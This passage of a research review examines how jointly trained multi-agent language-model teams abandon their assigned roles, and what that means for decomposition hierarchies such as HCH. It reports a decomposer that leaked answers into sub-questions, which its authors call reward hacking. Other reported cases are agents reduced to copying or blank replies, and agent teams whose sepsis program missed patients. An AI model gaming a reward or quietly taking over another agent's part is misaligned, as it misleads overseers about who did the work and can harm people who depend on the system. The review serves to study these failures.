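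*u*(*h*, *v*) = log *p*(*v* | *h*, *s*ᵣ) − log *p*(*v* | *h*, *s*₀)

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Only the differences between tokens' utilities matter, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged after they are rescaled to add up to 1. Role Anchor therefore takes the model's five most likely tokens and subtracts their average utility from each token's utility to get the centered utility, *ū*.

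It then compares these values with those of a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If *C* is the set of candidate tokens, the penalty at one position is

*L* = (1/|*C*|) Σ (*ū*(*v*) − *ū*₀(*v*))²

where *ū*₀ comes from the frozen copy. Training maximizes the reward minus *λ* times the average penalty, added up over the models that have roles. The designer chooses *λ*, which sets how strongly the anchor holds.

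Suppose there are only two candidates, "#1" and "Pecos". Before training, the role prompt gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the neutral prompt gives 0.5 to each. Their role utilities are log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.470 and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.916. Subtracting the average, −0.223, leaves 0.693 and −0.693. If training makes each candidate's probability the same under both prompts, both utilities become 0, and the penalty is (0.693² + 0.693²) / 2 ≈ 0.48.

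| Situation | "#1" and "Pecos" with the role prompt | "#1" and "Pecos" with the neutral prompt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| The role prompt loses its effect | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.48 |
| "Pecos" becomes more likely under both prompts | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 |

The last row shows a gap in the method. The decomposer now writes "Pecos" half the time, up from a fifth, but there is no penalty because the role prompt still multiplies the odds of "#1" by four. Cao and colleagues deliberately let the model change under both prompts, since it might be getting better at its task. The anchored decomposer did not drift this way in their experiments, but the formula does not prevent it.

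Role Anchor also depends on the choice of prompts. The decomposer's "neutral" prompt still begins "You are a question decomposer" and asks for "#N" references. It mainly omits the worked example and the ban on writing answers from the passages, so for this model, role utility measures the effect of a specific rule more than the effect of the role. The designers also had the advantage of knowing beforehand which violation to forbid.

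Before training, the role prompt lowered the share of sub-questions with answers to 13 percent, from 21 percent with the neutral prompt. Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the two prompts this way for any new system, because the anchor has little to preserve if the role prompt has little effect.

### How much of the gain came from leaving the role?

Role Anchor kept both models close to their original behavior, but accuracy fell, especially for the decomposer's team.

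| Measure after training | Final-answer reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and solver: accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions containing an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Reader: accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader: follows altered evidence | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader: accuracy with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |

Cao and colleagues report that 86 percent of the decomposer team's gain disappeared under the anchor. That figure averages the percentages from three runs, which had a spread of 19 points. Based on average accuracies, the gain fell from 31 points to 5.7, a loss of about 82 percent.

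The researchers treat the lost accuracy as a measure of how much the team's improvement depended on breaking roles. But the anchor penalizes any change in the role prompt's effect, which could include a better way of splitting questions as well as the leaking of answers. When the researchers varied *λ*, stronger anchoring reduced leaking almost steadily, while accuracy fell at intermediate strengths and partly recovered at the highest. If the lost accuracy measured only leaking, accuracy should have kept falling as leaking did.

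A more direct test would be to take the decomposer trained without an anchor, replace each leaked answer with the matching "#1" or "#2", and measure how much accuracy falls. This would separate the effect of the leaked answers from that of any other skill the decomposer had learned.

Cao and colleagues also looked at how the weights changed in each epoch. They defined a "drift direction" as the average update during the epochs when the unanchored models drifted most. Updates without the anchor partly aligned with that direction (0.50 for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader), while updates with the anchor had alignments close to zero. They conclude that the anchor redirects learning instead of suppressing it.

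This evidence is weak because the unanchored updates define the direction, so they are bound to align with it. Almost any unrelated update would score near zero in a space with so many dimensions. The anchored decomposer's successive updates also had little in common with one another, which may mean it was not learning much.

The anchor may make the reader slightly less accurate. The 6.7-point difference is about 12 of the 176 test questions. In the comparison of anchor strengths, accuracy rose from 34 percent without an anchor to 41 percent with a weak one. But the unanchored reader scored 44.7 percent in the main experiment, so that improvement may reflect variation between runs.

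### Are the roles worth the lost accuracy?

Cao and colleagues argue that the test score doesn't reflect the reasons for dividing the work, although a designer might reasonably let agents leave their roles if that produces more correct answers.

Their case is strongest for the reader. A company that updates its documents wants the answers to change with them. The altered passages imitate such an update, and the reader follows them 87 percent of the time with the anchor and 59 percent without it. This improvement could justify losing a few points of accuracy on old questions.

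For the decomposer, they argue that a capable model should plan while cheaper solvers do the work in parallel, and that leaked answers make the reasoning harder to audit. The argument about auditing is sound, because a reader of the sub-questions about Imperial can see that the decomposer chose Pecos County but not how it reached that choice. If the choice is wrong, the solver has no chance to correct it.

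The point about parallel work is less convincing. A sub-question that contains "#1" has to wait for the first answer, whereas one that names Pecos County can go to a solver immediately. Leaking does make the expensive model do more of the work, which defeats the purpose of having a cheap solver. But a designer who cares only about accuracy should first check whether the 7-billion-parameter model could do better answering the questions alone.

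The size of the trade-off probably depends on how strong the solver is. Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a very weak one, partly to imitate systems that pair a strong planner with a cheap worker and partly to increase the pressure to leak. A stronger solver could handle more of the abstract sub-questions, so leaking would add less to the reward. They did not vary the solver's size, so the 86 percent figure applies to one unusually mismatched pair of small models.

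Role Anchor is also unavailable to many designers. It requires the model's token probabilities, a frozen copy of the model and the ability to change its weights, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface. Training with it took roughly a fifth longer than training without it.

### Role loss in other trained teams

Joint training can also leave one agent doing little of the work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a planner that sets intermediate goals and a reasoning agent meant to carry them out. After training on final answers, the reasoning agent often copied or summarized the planner's messages or returned blank responses, and the planner did nearly all the work.

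Zhang and colleagues measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and checking how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Training sharply reduced the influence of the reasoning agent's messages. Accuracy on 500 math problems fell only from 75.0 to 74.4 percent, or three problems, so one could hardly tell from the score that one agent had stopped contributing.

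The researchers trace part of the problem to the training method, which divided the learning signal by the number of turns in a conversation. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Training therefore favors short conversations, and conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter. A prompt against trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6 percent. The full method reached 78.4 percent by removing the division, giving credit to messages that influenced later ones, and rewarding the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier mistakes when that helped.

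In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 36 combinations of team, task, model size and training setup, and gave every team member the same reward based on the final answer. In one kind of team, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesizer writes the final answer. The figures below are for 4-billion-parameter models solving math problems, with separately trained weights for each role.

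| Stage | Average worker correct | At least one worker correct | Team correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 63% | 54% |
| Step 100, the team's best | 56% | 73% | 68% |
| Step 180 | 34% | 47% | 61% |

By step 180, the workers were performing worse than before training, although the team was still performing better. On at least 14 percent of the problems (61 minus 47), the synthesizer gave a correct answer that no worker had reached, so it had taken on part of the workers' job, though it may have built on their unfinished attempts. About 42 percent of the workers' wrong answers received the full reward because the team's final answer was right.

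In a related team with three voters, accuracy also fell late in training when each voter's reward depended on its own answer, so the shared reward was not the only reason for such declines. But with a shared reward, a worker loses less reward for its mistakes whenever another member can repair them.

Another of these teams pairs a generator with an evaluator that can send answers back for revision. After training, an evaluator with 1.7 billion parameters rejected about 90 percent of the wrong answers that had been cut off by the length limit, but only 2 of the 99 wrong answers that were complete. It was mostly checking whether an answer was finished, and a fixed rule that returned every unfinished answer did about as well. When both models had 0.6 billion parameters, the evaluator's feedback often stated the answer, so an evaluator can start doing its partner's work even when the partner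 isn't much weaker.

This team still gained more from training on math than the others did. The 1.7-billion-parameter version solved 57.6 percent of the problems, compared with 48.4 percent for the same arrangement built from copies of a model trained alone. The generator had learned to finish mainly the answers that were likely to be right, so checking for completeness was useful. However, the team had no independent check on complete answers.

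Much larger models need protection against similar problems. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on a model built from a base with about a trillion parameters, describes "serial collapse", in which an orchestrator does everything itself even though it can create subagents. Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents, but this could lead the orchestrator to create many of them without meaningfully dividing the task. To prevent that, Moonshot also rewarded completed subtasks. It reduced both extra rewards to zero by the end of training so that the final model would be optimized only for good results. Moonshot also trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, because a correct final answer does not show that every subagent did its part. The report doesn't give rates for either failure, so we can't tell from it whether they become more or less common as models get larger.

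Training can also make agents more specialized. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a planning agent and a tool-using agent trained together reached 96 percent accuracy on a path-planning task, compared with 16 percent for agents trained separately and then combined. When the researchers swapped the two trained models, accuracy fell to 6 percent. The agents had clearly learned different jobs, but not necessarily the ones in their prompts. Swapping a decomposer that leaks answers with a solver that copies them would probably lower accuracy too.

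Whether trained agents keep their roles seems to depend on whether the team needs all of them. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained pairs of agents in a cooking game. In a kitchen where either agent could prepare and deliver a dish alone, one of them chose to wait 72 percent of the time. In a kitchen where neither could, the trained pair delivered about 7.6 dishes, and each agent delivered none by itself. Cao and colleagues' decomposer was more like an agent in the first kitchen, since it could read the passages and work out answers without the solver.

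Roles can fail to develop even when the model's weights stay fixed. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a search for better planner, critic and executor prompts. The executor's prompt gained content, but the other two stayed empty in every valid run. The extra agents added calls without improving the results. Role Anchor could not help here because it needs a fixed role prompt and trainable weights.

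### Rewarding each member for its own job

Developers can avoid some of these problems by giving each role a separate reward. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, did this for a searcher that collects evidence and a generator that answers from it. The generator may also abstain. Let *s* be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, *a* be 1 if the answer is correct, and *v* be 1 if the generator abstains, with each being 0 otherwise. The rewards are

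Searcher: *s*(1 − *v*)

Generator: *sa* + (1 − *s*)*v*

The searcher earns its reward by providing sufficient evidence that the generator uses, even if the generator then answers incorrectly. When the evidence is insufficient, the generator can earn a reward only by abstaining. In principle, this removes the incentive to guess or answer from memory that Cao and colleagues' reader had.

The actual training used a looser rule, which also counted the evidence as sufficient if the generator's answer was correct. A correct answer from memory could therefore still earn the reward. Park and colleagues did not test whether changing the evidence changed the generator's answers, so it is unclear how well the generator kept to its role.

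The team trained with separate rewards averaged 42.3 percent accuracy across seven sets of questions with one base model and 47.2 percent with another, compared with 40.3 and 45.6 percent for the best alternatives. Generators trained this way can learn to abstain too often, since abstaining is easier than answering. To counter this, the researchers added irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence during training, so that the generator had to practice answering despite them.

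A stricter option is to withhold the reward whenever an agent breaks its role. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor for how much its student improves, so the tutor can take a shortcut much like the decomposer's and give away the solution. A model judge reads what the student saw and fails the conversation if the tutor provided the solution or left only trivial work. There is no equivalent of *λ* to adjust, so a larger gain in the student's score can't make up for breaking this rule.

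Such a rule would be easy to try on Cao and colleagues' decomposer, because their software already checks the sub-questions for the known answer. The rule would need to catch more than exact names, though, because a decomposer that could no longer write "Pecos County" might describe the county closely enough for the solver to identify it.

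## Do the same failures threaten a hierarchy that splits a question into parts?

The decomposer and solver that Cao and colleagues trained formed a very small decomposition hierarchy, and the decomposer did not leave the answers to the solver. Together with the failures in agent conversations, this suggests an argument against building larger hierarchies from language models:

1. Each call in a hierarchy has an assigned part, such as splitting a question, answering one piece of it or checking an answer.
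2. Language models often abandon their assigned parts.
3. A hierarchy divides the work only if each call does its own part.
4. A hierarchy of language models will therefore often fail to divide the work.

The argument assumes that calls in a hierarchy lose their roles about as often as agents in a conversation do, and that the rest of the hierarchy can't correct the resulting errors. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the hierarchy is built and trained.

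### What part does each call have?

In HCH, every participant has the same job. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of such schemes by the research organization Ought, describes the intended behavior: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." To multiply 351 by 5,019, for example, a participant might ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, then add 5,019 to the sum of their answers. Nobody plays a customer or a hotel, so a participant has no partner's identity to take over. It is also always clear who asks and who answers, much as it is between a doctor and a patient, where most models echoed less.

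Many of the failures in agent conversations therefore have little room in a tree where each call receives one question, replies once and ends.

| Failure | Could it happen in a tree of single-use calls? |
|---|---|
| Role flipping | A call could return an instruction instead of an answer, but the two sides could not keep working in swapped roles |
| Echoing | Unlikely, because the caller and the call have the same identity |
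| Courtesy loop | No, because a call ends when it replies |
| Flake reply | Yes, a call could return "I will work this out" as its answer |
| Instruction drift | Only if a call reads many replies or writes a very long answer |
| Role drift | Yes, a call that should check an answer could rewrite it |

Flake replies and role drift can occur without a conversation, so the argument still has some force. It is stronger for practical systems than for HCH because engineers often give different model calls different jobs. Cao and colleagues' decomposer, for example, would leave its role by answering a question directly, which a participant in HCH is allowed to do.

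### What a fresh context prevents

A hierarchy differs from an agent conversation mainly in how much text each call receives. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the goal as solving hard problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who don't know the big picture. Suppose a tree has five levels below the top, and each call above the bottom level produces three sub-questions. The tree contains 364 calls (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243), but none receives more than its own question and three replies. In a conversation of 364 messages, the call that writes the last message has the 363 earlier ones in its context.

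Role flips in CAMEL and echoing in the Salesforce negotiations tended to come late in a conversation. If these failures happened because the system prompt lost influence or a pattern built up over several messages, a call that ends after one reply should mostly avoid them.

Other failures happened too early for fresh contexts to have prevented them. Assistant models playing a user often answered their own question in a single reply, and the specialists in Maliha and colleagues' teams seemed to stray from their roles even though each wrote only about one message.

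A fresh context also protects the call that answers a question better than the call that asks it, because the answering call has the usual role of an assistant. If the software presents sub-questions and replies as a chat, the asking call is in the same awkward position as CAMEL's trader, and it has to stay there longer with each sub-question it asks.

Ought's review contains a possible solution, which Ought proposed because its human workers had only 15 minutes each. One worker could write a sub-question, and another could continue from the notes once the answer arrived. With a language model, the software could start a new call after every answer and give it the question, the notes and all the replies so far in one message, so that no call would take part in a conversation.

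Results on ordinary tasks suggest that even a short conversation can lower a model's performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt. Across 15 models, average performance was 90 percent when the whole instruction came in one message and 65 percent when it was revealed gradually. Performance fell even in conversations of two turns.

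The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full answer too early and then relied on it. This is a failure to solve the task rather than a loss of role, and a call in a hierarchy differs from these models because it has a record of the information it requested. Still, the result is a good reason to put everything a call needs into a single message.

### A million small steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) tested fresh contexts on a very large scale. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Earlier reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with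 up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

MAKER made new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next prompt.

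Several calls attempted each move, and the software accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a system that makes one call per move would almost certainly fail long before the millionth move. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of accepting a wrong move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used this lead and completed all the moves without an error.

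The formula assumes that calls make mistakes independently, which was not always true. On one move, the vote took 18 rounds because many calls misread the same position. To reduce shared mistakes, the software also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Roughly a tenth of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. In one of them, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, then repeated the same moves until it reached the length limit. A call can therefore get stuck in a loop even without a conversation partner, because its own output becomes part of its context.

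MAKER offers encouraging but narrow evidence about roles. Meyerson and colleagues chose not to use human job titles and treated each agent's subtask as its role. The software read only a move and a position from each answer, so any plan for the rest of the game could not reach later calls. The prompt also began with "You are a helpful assistant", so any pull toward the assistant character helped the system.

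The experiment does not show that models can stay in harder roles. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to decide how to split the problem, and every call had the same task. The experiment also combined fresh contexts, voting and format checks, so their separate effects are unknown.

A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues is closer to HCH. One kind of agent split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and gave a rule for combining the results, and the software repeated this for each part. Other agents solved the smallest problems or voted on the proposed splits and solutions. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers.

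This shows that models can divide a problem recursively without special training, at least for a task with well-known ways to divide it. But the researchers kept the tree's maximum depth constant and varied the number of votes, so the experiment is a better measure of the benefit of voting than of splitting. They also don't report how often an agent solved a problem it was supposed to split.

### A team that kept to its assignments

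*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite of role drift in teams whose members had separate contexts. A manager agent divided a software project into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer agent, so the team was effectively a hierarchy with one level below the top. The programmers could not message one another, but they all worked in a shared folder.

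One project was a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000, but they could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95 percent. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445 ((27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100).

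A single agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught about 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second project, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

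Sticking to their assignments seems to have been part of the programmers' problem. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviors statistically, the average gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4. This doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. The model that labeled the behaviors also had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its labels. In the recommender project, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

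Separate contexts may help agents keep to their parts, but this team also needed someone to look beyond the individual parts. Ought warned that in a hierarchy, too, every participant can act sensibly on what it sees while the overall answer goes wrong, because nobody sees the whole. The team was more exposed to this danger than HCH would be, because its manager had no tools for writing or editing files, whereas the participant at the top of HCH combines the answers and can reject a bad one.

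### When the history comes back

The case for fresh contexts is weaker when a system keeps its agents' histories, as practical systems often do. Srinivasan and colleagues' software adds each new task or message to the agent's existing context. An agent that receives ten messages in one project therefore accumulates a conversation, even though it can't read other agents' conversations.

Some versions of HCH also keep histories. In strong HCH, a participant can send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted, while in weak HCH each copy answers only once. Follow-up messages make the system more powerful in theory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post about how hard a problem different schemes could solve, places weak HCH in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and strong HCH in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can always solve eventually.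 These results concern ideal participants, so they don't measure how much practical systems would lose by using single-use calls. But they show that a designer who gives up follow-up messages to keep roles stable may also give up some ability.

One way to limit the damage is to save each state of an agent so that others can consult it again, as Ought suggests. This is impossible with a human, but software can copy a model's context exactly. If an agent drifted after its fifth message, the caller could return to the version saved after the first, but only if the caller noticed the drift.

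Long messages are a separate problem, because even a new call can receive a whole book. Ought's solution is to pass pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of text, and let each call open only the ones it needs. A call that summarizes a book could read a few sentences and send pointers to the rest to other calls. This would keep each context short, but each call would also have to decide which pointers to open, and it can get that wrong.

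### Answering instead of splitting

A call with a fresh context can still answer a question directly instead of splitting it. This is a problem when the question is too hard for the call. But splitting an easy question wastes calls, and in iterated amplification, direct answers are even the purpose of training.

Ought's review warns that a person who "takes on too much work" can introduce errors that affect the whole computation, especially if she doesn't say how far others can rely on her result. Language models seem likely to take on too much. The models that Laban and colleagues tested often attempted complete answers before they had the information they needed, and assistant training generally rewards answering.

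A call can also make the reverse mistake and pass the whole question down unchanged. To keep this from continuing forever, Ought proposes giving each call a budget, a maximum number of further calls that it divides among its sub-questions. If every call just passes the question down, the budget eventually runs out and the question remains unanswered.

Rewarding a hierarchy only for correct final answers can make one call more likely to do another's work, as happened with the decomposer that put answers into its sub-questions. Cao and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Checking the final answer more reliably would not solve the problem, because a correct answer does not show which model did the work.

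Iterated amplification in its original form does not create this incentive, because the model that learns to split questions imitates a human's examples and earns no reward for the final answer. But even for toy problems, Christiano and colleagues needed tens of thousands of these examples, and training took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers. They argue that for realistic tasks, learning to split questions will still take far fewer resources than learning to answer them directly. A developer with many questions with known answers but few examples of good splits might nevertheless prefer to reward final answers.

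That choice could be especially harmful for the problems amplification is meant to solve. If nobody can judge the answers to the hardest questions, the developer has to train on easier ones, where a decomposer that can work out the answer gets more reward by giving it to a weak solver. On a question too hard for the decomposer, the same habit would put a guess into the sub-questions, and the solver would probably return that guess as its answer. No one has tested this in a large hierarchy, but it is a more serious concern than role flipping because it can happen without a long conversation or a persona.

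### Which roles are worth keeping?

Losing a persona may do little harm when the task is to answer questions correctly, because having one may not improve accuracy in the first place. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added personas to the system prompts of models from four families and tested them on 2,410 factual questions. The personas did not improve performance over prompts without one, and the effect of any particular persona was largely random.

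The study used models that are now old and tested only factual questions, so it provides no evidence about simulations, which depend on the persona. A simulated patient that turns into a helpful assistant is useless for training therapists, even if its statements are accurate. But a hierarchy that answers questions can usually do without personas, as MAKER did, and persona drift is then not a risk.

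Losing a function such as checking is different, because the other calls depend on it. Suppose a hierarchy needs all 100 of its sub-answers to be correct, and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Without a check, all 100 are correct about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a verifier finds and corrects nine out of ten errors, that rises to about 90 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰). If the verifier starts writing plans instead of checking, the figure falls back to about 37 percent, even if the plans are good.

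Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether giving one agent an explicit responsibility would make their teams safer. In one version, the manager appointed a programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document describing the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team in the sepsis project, in percentage points of cases caught. The last column gives the share of that improvement statistically associated with testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

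| Arrangement | Improvement | Share associated with the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The lead and the document seem to have worked in different ways. The document barely changed how often the agents tested the program, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious within their own parts. Having a lead meant that someone looked at the whole program. Combining the two was the most reliable arrangement in both software projects. The lead alone was less consistent, particularly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

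Instructing every programmer to fix safety problems in any part of the program did not close the gap. Reviewers did not reliably help either, even those told to consider the safety of the whole system, possibly because the lead's assignment was the finished program, whereas the others had a general duty on top of their own work. If agents tend to do exactly what they are assigned, a designer can assign the missing check to one of them.

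A decomposition hierarchy could include a similar role. Ought's review describes a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, which a participant can then ask others to inspect. But the tree may be far too large for any one participant to read, so the inspection would also have to be split into small parts. Ought expects this to be difficult for the same reasons that solving any complex problem in small pieces is hard.
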